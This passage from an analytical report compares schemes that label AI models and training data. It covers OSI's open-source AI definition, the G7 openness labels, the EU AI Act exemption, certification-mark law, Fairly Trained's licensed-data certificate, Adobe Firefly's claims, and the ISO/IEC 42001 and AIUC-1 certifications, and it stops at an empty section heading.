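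The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* rejects the comparison between training data and source code. Programmers write the Linux kernel line by line and can reliably rebuild it from its source, but even a model's own developers struggle to reproduce a training run. Volunteers who studied existing systems for OSI thought the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a model than the data did. Releasing the data can also raise legal problems. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records but not to publish them. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) adds that European copyright law allows some training on protected works but not their redistribution. OSI fears that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

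OSI has the better argument about modification, since developers routinely adapt a model by training it further on their own data, starting from its weights. But its critics are more convincing on verification, because the definition relies on developers' own careful descriptions of the data they can't share. If a developer left a collection of pirated novels out of that description, the published files might not reveal the omission. A skilled outsider could test the description by building the "substantially equivalent" system, but that would mean paying for another training run, and a difference between the two models could have many causes.

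It isn't entirely clear when a developer may withhold data. OSI's explanatory answers state that data anyone may copy and reshare "must be shared", and they count all legally shareable data among the things needed to modify a model. But the definition requires only a description of the data and a list of places to find it. Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* (2026) interprets the definition as not requiring developers to publish the dataset.

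### Who meets the definition, and who uses the words

During drafting, OSI's volunteers tested the definition on about a dozen models. Five passed: Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible licences, or both.

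The Open Source Initiative (OSI) stresses that these results are "not certifications of any kind". It reviews legal documents and has no plans to review individual AI systems, just as it never reviewed individual programs. Reviewing only the licence left little unchecked in software, because the licence was most of what mattered, but an AI developer can use an approved licence and still publish nothing about its data. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey of open models had an OSI-approved licence, and warns that this doesn't mean they meet the AI definition. A developer that presents the licence as proof that the whole model is open source overstates what the OSI approved.

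Meta, the most prominent user of the contested label, marketed its Llama models as open source, although the European Open Source AI Index found little about them open except the weights. The Llama licence also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. When OSI published its definition, Meta told reporters that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that older ones didn't capture the complexity of current models. Mark Zuckerberg had already argued, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), that downloadable models let developers train and adapt their own versions and avoid dependence on one supplier. This is a fair argument for releasing weights, but it isn't a reason to give a release with secret data and restricted use the same name as one without them.

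Mitchell (2024), in *OSI AI*, doubts that OSI could settle what "open source AI" means by publishing a definition. He writes that OSI wanted the industry to defer to it voluntarily, but the dispute over training data had already ruined any claim to consensus, and calling the text the industry's "first" definition invited others to write their own.

By autumn 2026 Meta was using the more modest term "open-weight". Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (15 October 2026) applies it to the model and describes the model's licence terms as "limited commercial". Businesses with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement before offering the model as a service, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases models under permissive licences without such a revenue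 limit. Fully open models remain scarce. EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026), which summarises a European workshop, names OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus as examples, and notes that people don't yet regard such models as among the most capable.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is open to revising the first version of its definition. In 2026 it set up a two-year fellowship whose tasks include exploring revisions. It also invited researchers, companies and officials to its first *Open Source AI Salon* (2026) on 21 October to examine the definition's effects.

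### Grades of openness

A developer that narrowly misses a yes-or-no label gets no credit for what it did release, so it may as well release less or claim the label anyway. The Model Openness Framework, which White, Haddad and colleagues published in 2024 and the Linux Foundation's AI arm promotes, has three grades instead. A release's grade depends on which components it includes, such as code, datasets and documents, and under what licences. The lowest grade, Class III or "Open Model", requires the final weights, the architecture and basic documentation. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Class I, "Open Science", also requires the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and intermediate versions of the weights.

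Under this scheme, a developer that releases only weights and documents can describe its model truthfully, and one that releases more gets credit for it. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* notes that OSI's definition drew on the Linux Foundation's analysis of components. But a Class III holder may legitimately call its release an "Open Model" while keeping the training code and data secret, and few customers will ask which class the release belongs to. The framework also relies heavily on what developers report about their own releases.

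The Open Source Initiative (OSI) used to resist grading openness, and in 2025 its then director insisted that a system either passes the threshold for open source or fails it, as with Linux. A year later OSI helped the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) draft a statement that openness "is not binary". The ministers proposed four labels and asked developers to state which components they release. Their "Open Source AI" label is stricter about data than OSI's own definition, because a developer may withhold data only if sharing it is legally or technically impossible. OSI (2026) acknowledges this difference. Under the G7 labels, a model with DeepSeek's permissive licence but unpublished training data is "Open Weights AI", and Muse Spark Open is "Weights Available AI" because its licence has commercial restrictions. The labels are not binding, and the G7 named nobody to check them.

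### What the EU's exemption adds to the prize

Openness can also reduce a developer's legal duties in the EU. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53(2) lifts both duties for a model under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Article 54(6) also spares qualifying providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Qualifying providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 2(12) separately exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules.

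The exemption for general-purpose models doesn't cover the most capable ones, those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude licences that limit use to research or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. A revenue ceiling like Meta's would presumably disqualify a licence for the same reason.

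| Test | Training code | Training data | Restrictions on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSI definition | Required | Detailed description; OSI's guidance also expects shareable data | Not allowed |
| G7 "Open Source AI with Open Data" | Required | All of it | Not allowed |
| G7 "Open Source AI" | Required | All that can be shared | Not allowed |
| G7 "Open Weights AI" | Not required | Not required | Not allowed |
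| G7 "Weights Available AI" | Not required | Not required | Allowed |
| AI Act exemption, Article 53(2) | Not required | Public summary | Not allowed |

All six require public weights. A developer could therefore qualify for the legal exemption while falling far short of OSI's definition, and could truthfully tell customers that EU law treats its model as open source.

A legal reward also makes false claims more attractive. In the licensed-data example, certifiers had to catch 27.5% of imitators to deter them from faking a label worth 60. If the label also saved its holder 20 in legal costs, it would be worth 80, and certifiers would have to catch 37.5%. Honest holders would also gain the 20, so more honest companies and more imitators would want the label. Developers would also have more reason to lobby for a loose meaning of "open source", because lobbying is cheaper than faking compliance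 with a strict one.

Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, but the Commission can demand information and, under Article 101, fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers protect the exemption better than they protect the term "open source", because a developer that fulfils all its ordinary duties under the Act doesn't need the exemption and can still call its model open source in advertisements.

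### What the owner of a certification mark may and may not do

A label with a registered owner would have much stronger protection. Section 45 of the Lanham Act (15 U.S.C. § 1127) allows certification marks for a product's "mode of manufacture" as well as for its quality or origin, and training fits that description. After the owner files its standard with the USPTO, which publishes it, the owner can sue anyone who uses the mark, or a confusingly similar one, without permission. Having an owner also helps when no single label holder wants to pay for a lawsuit that benefits all of them.

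In return, section 14(5) (15 U.S.C. § 1064(5)) imposes duties on the owner. If the owner breaks them, anyone the mark harms can petition to cancel it, and so can the Federal Trade Commission. One duty is to control how others use the mark. In *Midwest Plastic Fabricators v. Underwriters Laboratories* (1990), a federal appeals court held that the owner must take reasonable steps to keep the public from being misled, but need not prevent every misuse. An owner that granted the mark and never checked how it was used would risk losing it.

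The owner of a certification mark may not produce or sell the goods it certifies. Meta could not register one for open models and put it on Muse Spark Open, although an independent body could certify the model. The owner also may not use the mark for anything except certification, so the mark can't also be the owner's brand for products of the same kind.

The most important rule for a label that companies want to keep exclusive is that the owner may not "discriminately" refuse to certify anyone who meets the standard, or withdraw the mark from a holder that still meets it. The standard can be as demanding as the owner likes, within the limits of competition law, which matter when competitors write the rules. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit that, with other steel conduit makers, had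 packed a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of an influential code.

The European Union has had its own certification mark, registered by the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), since October 2017. Under Article 83 of Regulation 2017/1001, the owner cannot be in the business of supplying the kind of goods or services it certifies. The mark may cover how a product was made but not its geographical origin, so it couldn't certify that a developer trained a model in Europe. The owner must file rules stating who may use the mark, how it tests products and supervises the mark's use, and what penalties apply. If it doesn't take reasonable steps against misuse, it can lose the mark under Article 91. The regulation has no explicit counterpart to the American ban on refusing qualified applicants, which may leave a European owner more room to choose who uses its mark, though its own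 published rules and competition law still bind it.

A collective mark, by contrast, shows that a company belongs to an association. Under Articles 74 and 75 of the EU regulation, the association sets its conditions of membership and files them along with the rules for using the mark. American law also recognises collective marks, and the duty in section 14(5) to admit everyone who meets a standard doesn't apply to them. A group of AI developers could therefore choose its members, subject to competition law. But the mark would guarantee only membership, and the value of any standard behind it would depend on the association's willingness to discipline its members, which was the weak point of Responsible Care.

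An American certifier of AI training has less control over who joins than Buchanan's golf club does. The club can stop admitting members when the course gets crowded, but the owner of a certification mark can't stop at ten holders to keep the label rare, or reject a developer because existing holders dislike the company. It could require every holder to have gone three years without a court finding that it had used pirated data. That rule might exclude the unpopular applicant, but it would also exclude any existing holder with such a finding against it.

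## Fairly Trained: a label for models trained on licensed data

Fairly Trained is a non-profit that decides who may carry its badge, whereas nobody owns the phrase "open source". Its label is the closest real counterpart to the invented label for licensed data. According to Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, founder Ed Newton-Rex resigned in November 2023 from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, because it trained on copyrighted work without artists' permission.

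Fairly Trained launched in January 2024 with nine certified companies. Holloway, a news editor for an association of self-published authors, pointed out that its name plays on Fairtrade. The name could mislead buyers, because Fairtrade sets minimum prices for many crops, whereas Fairly Trained requires only that rights holders consent. Fairly Trained's *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* argues that rights holders who can refuse permission can also bargain for payment and credit.

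### What counts as licensed

A certificate can cover a whole organisation or a single model. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* allows four sources of training data:

- material that a party with the necessary rights has provided explicitly for training, under a contract
- material under an open licence that suits the intended use
- works in the public domain worldwide
- material that the developer fully owns

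The public-domain rule can exclude works that are out of copyright in the United States. A novel published in 1925 is in the public domain there, but if its author died in 1970, EU copyright lasts until the end of 2040. The open-licence rule also excludes some material that anyone can download. For example, a licence that forbids commercial use would not suit a company that sells a music generator.

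The contract rule is more generous to developers. A licence from a record label or stock-photo library counts as consent, even if the individual musicians or photographers never discussed AI with the label or library. Fairly Trained acknowledges that creators disagree about whether this is enough. It chose to first distinguish developers who license their data from those who scrape it, and planned to address finer questions, such as opt-in versus opt-out, in later certificates.

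A developer can't get the label if it relies on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, or on a similar exception elsewhere. This applies even if a court has found the training lawful, because the label certifies permission rather than legality. Making a model open doesn't qualify it either. OLMo, one of the models that passed the Open Source Initiative's test, has public training data, but much of it comes from web pages whose authors never agreed to its use.

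The same rules apply to any outside model that a developer builds on and to any model that generates synthetic training data. Otherwise a developer could have a chatbot trained on pirated novels write new stories and then claim to own them. This requirement probably excludes many small language models from certification, because developers often train them partly on the output of larger ones.

Applicants must also have a robust process for checking that their suppliers hold the rights they license, and must keep records of the data used in each training run.

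### Written answers and a yearly fee

An applicant fills in a short online form, then sends a written submission and pays a fee. Fairly Trained reviews the answers and may ask for more information. A successful applicant then pays an annual fee, and Fairly Trained re-evaluates the certificate every year. Companies with less than $100,000 in yearly revenue pay $150 to apply and $500 a year. Those with more than $10 million pay $500 to apply and $6,000 a year.

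The questions mostly concern the training data and the internal procedures for keeping employees from using other data. Newton-Rex told Scientific American in early 2024 that "a lot of this is trust-based right now" and that his organisation didn't go into developers' systems. Fairly Trained judges whether the data an applicant describes would meet the standard, but trusts the applicant to describe all of it. A music company that listed forty licensed catalogues and left out a folder of pirated recordings would probably pass.

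This makes the scheme a certification label that relies mainly on the applicant's own declaration. An outside certifier makes the decision and can refuse an applicant whose licences are inadequate or whose text encoder came from a developer that scraped its training data. This review will catch honest mistakes and careless applicants but not many liars, and the process doesn't include technical proof of what went into a training run.

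Newton-Rex thought trust was adequate for the time being because companies that trained without permission were "pretty open about it". That was reasonable in early 2024, when developers publicly defended scraping as fair use. It is less reasonable now that admitting to pirated data has proved very expensive for one developer. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says developers have also become more secretive about their data, partly to avoid liability.

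Fairly Trained's fees could hardly pay for deeper checks. If thirteen holders all paid the top rate, the fees would total $78,000 a year, less than some individual factories spent on ISO 14001 certification.

The fees also give Fairly Trained some of the same incentives as TRUSTe. A large applicant brings in $500 if it is refused and $6,500 in the first year if it is accepted. But Fairly Trained has backers who would dislike a lax label. Its supporters at launch included Universal Music Group and the Association of American Publishers, and the association's president sat on Fairly Trained's advisory committee. The Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA became supporters within months. These organisations want developers to pay for licences, so they have reason to complain about a certified developer that doesn't, but only if they can see the violation.

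Fairly Trained expects certificate holders to report when their practices no longer meet the standard, and it then withdraws the certificate. It may also withdraw a certificate, without a refund, if it learns something new that would have changed its decision. If a developer starts using unlicensed data and doesn't report it, the next scheduled check is another review. Besides loss of the badge, the published penalty is at most a lost fee of $6,000. As in the invented example, a penalty that small deters imitators only if the certifier catches nearly all of them, and it is unlikely to catch that many from written answers.

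### A certificate for one part of a system

Many AI products combine several models trained on different data. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification*, from August 2024, gives the example of an image generator made of three models: a text encoder, a U-Net and an autoencoder. The text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers. The U-Net starts from random noise and uses these numbers to remove it step by step until a compressed version of an image remains. The autoencoder then expands this to full size.

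A developer might train one of these models and download the others. The first version of Stable Diffusion, for example, paired a U-Net of 860 million parameters with a text encoder of 123 million that OpenAI had trained on image-caption pairs from the internet. If another developer retrained the U-Net, the largest part of the product, on licensed photographs but kept the encoder, the product would still fail Fairly Trained's test, because its ability to match words to images would come partly from scraped captions.

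Companies could already certify individual models, but an August 2024 update gave these certifications a separate badge and required companies to tell users which parts of a system are certified. The first two companies certified under the new rules were Jen, for the diffusion models in its music generator, and Kits AI, for its voice and instrument models. As with the graded labels for openness, a developer now gets credit for partial compliance.

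A certificate for some of a company's models can easily be made to look as if it covers the whole company. Wieduwilt's *This AI lets you make money from voices & it's ethical too!* reproduces a Kits AI advertisement with a round badge that reads "Fairly Trained AI Provider Certified 2024". Smaller text below the badge lists the voice and instrument models as the certified ones. The advertisement as a whole is accurate, but someone who saw only the badge would think that Fairly Trained had approved the provider. The year on the badge helps customers see when the certificate is out of date.

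### Thirteen holders and no frontier model

An undated list on Fairly Trained's website names thirteen holders of its label, none of which is a frontier model. Eleven make music or other sound, including a virtual death-metal band called Frostbite Orckings. The other two are Voicemod, which changes users' voices, and KL3M, a language model from 273 Ventures.

In the Scientific American interview, Newton-Rex knew of no large language model that could qualify. Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* reported that one, KL3M, had been certified by March 2024. KL3M is a small model for business use, trained largely on legal and government documents, so it shows that a language model can meet the standard but not that a frontier general-purpose chatbot could.

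Fairly Trained's list of certified companies is shorter than the announcements suggest. Fairly Trained had named sixteen certified companies by August 2024, but Jen, Kits AI and the image-generation company Bria are missing from the list. The list may be out of date, or it may leave out certificates for individual models. However, Bria was one of the original nine, and a customer who looked it up couldn't tell whether it had lost its certificate, let it lapse or still held it. Fairly Trained should publish the date of each certificate and the reason for each removal.

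### Why the large developers stay out

A large developer could easily pay the fee, but meeting the standard is harder. Newton-Rex said he had approached small companies first because they move faster, and that many of the largest developers couldn't qualify anyway. Holloway notes that OpenAI claimed in 2023 that training AI without copyrighted material would be impossible.

"Impossible" was too strong. Besides KL3M, there are two models that Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) trained on *The Common Pile v0.1*, their eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed and public-domain text. Each has seven billion parameters and performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and its seven-billion version was the smallest in the range. To meet the standard, a frontier developer would have to give up most of the web or negotiate with an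 enormous number of rights holders.

It often isn't clear who those rights holders are. In a June 2026 Techdirt post, Joe Mullin argues that a Californian bill requiring developers to list the copyrighted works they train on would be practically impossible to obey. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works, and ownership information online is often missing or unverifiable. Mullin's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposes the bill, but a developer that wanted the label would face the same problem with records. To be safe, it would have to leave out everything of unknown origin.

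A large developer also can't qualify by buying licences from now on. The rules cover all the data used to build the certified model, so the developer would have to start training again from scratch, without its older models or the synthetic text they had produced.

American courts haven't forced developers to train only on licensed data. Kupferschmid (2026), writing for a rights holders' group in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, reports more than 100 copyright cases against AI companies, most of which depend on fair use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the main rulings of 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval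 on 20 July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria found Meta's training transformative on the evidence presented, but thought authors might well win if they could prove that AI-generated substitutes were diluting the market for their books. A third judge ruled against the legal-research company ROSS, whose tool was not generative, and that case is on appeal.

The *Bartz* settlement gives developers a strong reason to avoid pirated books, but a much weaker reason to license books. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer may buy one copy of a novel, scan it and train on it, all for the price of a paperback. Doing so disqualifies the developer from Fairly Trained's label, because the author hasn't agreed. While the ruling stands, developers who want the label must pay for licences that the law doesn't require. If higher courts adopted Chhabria's reasoning about market dilution, many developers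 would need licences anyway, and the extra cost of the label would fall.

### "Commercially safe" without a certifier

Fairly Trained controls who appears on its list but has less control over its name. Its certification requirements contain no rules on displaying the badge and don't mention a registered certification mark. The phrase "fairly trained" comes close to describing what the label certifies. According to Heavner and Segers (2025), descriptiveness is a common obstacle to registration in the United States, so the round logo would be easier to defend than the words. Fairly Trained doesn't appear to have publicly pursued anyone for misuse, perhaps because the badge is still little known and few people have had reason to forge it.

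A company doesn't need to forge the label if it can call its model "ethically trained" or "commercially safe" instead. Adobe has done this most successfully with Firefly, an image generator introduced in March 2023. Adobe says it trained Firefly on licensed images from its Adobe Stock library, openly licensed material and public-domain works. That sounds almost the same as Fairly Trained's standard, but Adobe isn't on the list of label holders, and its claim is self-declared.

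Its first weakness concerned consent. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) notes that some photographers and illustrators hadn't understood that their agreements with Adobe Stock allowed the company to train generative models on their work. Adobe had a licence, and later paid contributors a bonus for the use of their images. But it is doubtful that the contributors had provided the images "explicitly" for training, as Fairly Trained's contract rule requires, since many uploaded them before Firefly existed.

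Bloomberg's April 2024 article *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated. Contributors had made them with Midjourney and other rival generators and uploaded them to Adobe Stock. Midjourney's founder had said in 2022 that his company hadn't asked artists for consent. Adobe replied that it rigorously moderated every image in its stock library, including the very small subset made with AI, to keep out other people's intellectual property, trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names.

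Moderation of that kind can keep a picture of Mickey Mouse out of the training data, but it can't establish whether the generator that drew an innocuous landscape was trained on licensed paintings. Fairly Trained requires any model that produces synthetic training data to have been trained on licensed data itself, so the Midjourney images would probably have disqualified Firefly. Adobe hadn't promised to meet that rule and had no certificate to lose, so the consequence was some bad publicity.

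Adobe licensed far more of its data than most of its rivals, so calling it an imitator would be harsh. But any company can copy its phrase, which has no fixed meaning. The draft book *Dream machine* (2026) lists Firefly as "consent-trained" alongside Bria, Getty Images' generator and Moonvalley's video model Marey, which its makers market as the "clean" alternative to rivals from OpenAI and Google. The list doesn't show that Bria, unlike Firefly, had passed an outside review when Fairly Trained launched.

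"Commercially safe" also appeals to customers such as advertising agencies, which may care less about photographers' consent than about being sued over an image. Adobe indemnifies business customers, meaning that it promises to cover certain legal costs if someone claims that a Firefly image infringes copyright. Fairly Trained offers nothing comparable to customers of the companies it certifies. Microsoft and OpenAI also indemnify business customers against some copyright claims, although they train on web data without a licence for all of it. An agency that wants only legal protection can therefore get it from a developer that would fail Fairly Trained's test.

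Disclosure laws could make vague claims easier to test. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to disclose their data sources and whether these include copyrighted material, according to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use*. The EU also requires a public summary. Blankvoort and colleagues looked for these summaries in early 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Of the five they could assess, four passed, and the Swiss model Apertus received the top score. Developers write these documents themselves, but Fairly Trained could compare them with an applicant's private answers, and a journalist could compare them with the developer's advertising.

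### Whether buyers respond to AI labels

Developers have little reason to pay for licences if their customers ignore the label. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), an early study, used interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 more, sampled to match census proportions, to examine attitudes to AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A certification label significantly raised trust and willingness to use the AI in both situations, with a larger effect when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about data, such as privacy, but did less for worries about how well the AI performs.

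The results are encouraging for certifiers, but they concern trustworthy AI in general, not copyright, and they record only what people said they would do. Survey participants who see a label and then answer questions about trust can easily guess what the researchers are studying. They also don't have to pay more for the labelled product or give up a better one.

A later experiment, *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), was less favourable. It found that trust seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. If that pattern holds for training data, Fairly Trained's badge should raise trust most among musicians and publishers who know its supporters, and little among members of the public who have never heard of it. Participants also most wanted seals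 based on verification of the system, although they understood this type least. They might be disappointed to learn that Fairly Trained grants its badge mainly on the basis of written answers.

People can also read too much into a short label. In two experiments with nearly 5,000 American and British participants, reported in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, whether or not they were true. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article without human supervision. Although that label is a warning rather than a mark of quality, a customer could make the same kind of mistake with a badge that covers one model out of three.

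Unlike the research on eBay's seller badge, none of these studies measured purchases. A similar test for Fairly Trained would compare a music generator's sales and prices before and after it gained or lost the certificate. Most certificate holders are small companies that don't publish these figures.

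## ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1: who checks the certifier

Fairly Trained writes its own standard and decides who meets it, so buyers have to trust that it is competent. Certifiers of factories and office procedures are often accredited, which means a higher body has confirmed that they are competent and independent. Certifiers can now also be accredited to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how a company manages its AI.

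### A certificate for procedures

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. Like ISO 14001, it is a standard for management systems. It covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement, according to *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, a page from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service. John (2026), in *Your AI Is Creating New Risks. Is Your Auditor Looking for Them?*, notes that the standard sets out how a company should govern AI but not how to build it, because technical instructions would have been out of date by the time it was published.

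A company applying for ISO/IEC 42001 certification may leave out some of the standard's controls if it explains why in a Statement of Applicability, according to CertBetter's *How to Get ISO 42001 Certification in United Kingdom*. The certifier must make sure that the company hasn't left significant processes or risks out of the scope.

*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, reproduces the audit rules. In the first stage of the initial audit, auditors study the company's documents. In the second, they check whether the company follows its own policies and whether its management system works. They come back at least once a year and repeat the full assessment in the third year. They look only at samples, and every audit report must include a disclaimer about this.

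Suppose a developer's policy is to record the source of every dataset, and an auditor picks twenty datasets and confirms that the records exist. If the policy allows scraping, the developer could pass this check with a model trained entirely on unlicensed novels. Even if scraping is forbidden, the twenty datasets might not include the one that violates the policy.

A certifier could approve a developer without seeing any of its training data. Before the audit, the applicant tells the certifier which information it can't share, and the rules list source code and raw data as examples. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the applicant grants access. Because most of what the certifier learns is confidential, buyers wouldn't know whether it had seen the training data.

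The rules directly address one form of imitation, claiming that a certificate covers more than it does. Each ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must carry a notice that it doesn't authorise labelling products, processes or services. The holder may not put the certifier's mark on a product, or refer to the certificate in a way that implies that the certifier approved the product.

By January 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had announced a certificate for its AI management system and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to get one. Its help pages list the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and send users of the consumer versions to a separate page. This list only indicates the certificate's scope. Customers can request compliance documents from Anthropic, and anyone can ask the certifier, which must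 disclose the certificate's scope and status.

Anthropic hoped the certificate would assure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety". The certificate is some evidence of orderly management. It doesn't certify any particular Claude model or its training data, although someone who reads the announcement quickly might think it does.

### The chain behind the certificate

ISO and the IEC write ISO/IEC 42001 but don't certify companies against it. Schellman, an American audit firm, issued Anthropic's certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), also American, had accredited Schellman to do so. Accreditation bodies also assess one another, and under mutual-recognition agreements they treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. The International Accreditation Forum, an association of these bodies, set up the best-known agreement for certifiers of management systems.

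One accreditation may not satisfy every customer. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which develops standards and sells certification, announced in November 2025 that UKAS and its Dutch counterpart had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. It added accreditation from ANAB in March 2026. BSI would have needed only one of the three if customers everywhere treated them as interchangeable, though it may also have wanted the publicity of being the first to hold them all.

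To be accredited, a certifier has to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). Anthropic's certificate was issued about six months earlier.

To prevent conflicts of interest, ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out those clients' internal audits, even under a name such as "inspection" or "assessment", or outsource the certification work to another firm. A binding annex governs how many hours an audit must take. Under the general rules, the people who audit a client may not decide whether to certify it.

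The expertise requirements are less demanding. An auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. The team as a whole must also understand machine learning. Even so, one year is little preparation for judging how a frontier laboratory manages a training run. Through 2027, a team leader can count experience of three information-security audits in place of the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits otherwise required.

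Applicants still choose and pay their certifier under accreditation, but the accreditation body can observe the certifier at work. In September 2025, UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India as part of a pilot. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation, and twelve more were applying. A certifier can prepare for an observed audit, so these visits are better evidence of what it can do than of what it usually does.

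### How to check a certificate

A buyer should start with the certificate, which must name the holder, the certifier and the standard, describe the scope, and give a unique code and an expiry or renewal date. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must also identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on. A buyer who wants to know about training data should ask for that version of the Statement, because it lists the controls the company left out.

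The next step is to look up the certifier with the accreditation body. UKAS lists accredited certifiers by category on its website and has a search service called CertCheck. The buyer also needs to check that the certifier's official schedule includes the relevant standard, because accreditation covers only the standards listed there. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for Schellman, for example, includes information-security management, but a buyer could not have concluded anything about AI from it, since ISO/IEC 42001 didn't exist yet. The buyer can then ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid.

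A real certificate can come from an unaccredited certifier. In *Accreditation & Validity*, AQX Cert calls itself a "private commercial certification body". It offers its certificates for marketing and for supplier checks that accept private certification, but warns that they aren't valid for government tenders requiring official ISO accreditation. Another page under AQX Cert's name says that an "International Evaluation and Certification Center" has officially accredited it, and that its status "may be verified" with that centre's own oversight board. Both pages are undated, and one may have replaced the other. Anyone can found an organisation and call it an accreditation body, so a buyer should check that the accreditation comes from the recognised national body.

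Buyers whose tenders require accreditation reject an unaccredited certificate, but other customers may go on accepting it even after someone spots it. Accredited certifiers have to act when a client misuses a certificate. They can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publish the offence, or sue. These powers are greater than Fairly Trained's published ones, but an accredited certifier has no contract with a company that invents a certificate or buys one elsewhere.

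### AIUC-1 and its owner's many roles

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, systems that make decisions and act without constant human oversight. Its owner is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that raised $15 million before its public launch in July 2025. According to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist was an early Anthropic employee, and an Anthropic co-founder is among AIUC's investors.

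AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, which address safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An agent has to withstand thousands of hostile test prompts, such as attempts to make it leak customer data or take an action it shouldn't. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, this testing examines a product directly. But it covers only the agent's behaviour, so an agent built on a model trained on pirated books could pass.

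| Task | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | ISO and IEC committee | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Approving auditors | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Collecting audit evidence | Certifier | Approved audit firm |
| Testing the product | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |
| Helping applicants fix faults | Forbidden to the certifier | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | Certifier | AIUC |
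| Selling related insurance | Not part of the scheme | AIUC, with insurance companies |

Schellman was also the first audit firm approved for AIUC-1. Schellman (2026) calls itself "accredited" in the announcement's headline but "authorized" in the text, where it also mentions that ANAB has accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. The AIUC-1 accreditation comes from AIUC itself, though readers could easily assume that ANAB granted both.

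The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributed to the standard, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's team first assesses where the applicant falls short, then works with it to close the gaps. This may well make agents safer, but it also means AIUC later judges the results of its own advice, which ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, considers this concentration of roles the most important issue with the scheme, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC can sell more certificates if its standard is easier to meet, and more certificates bring more potential insurance customers. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings.

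### Does an insurer have reason to be strict?

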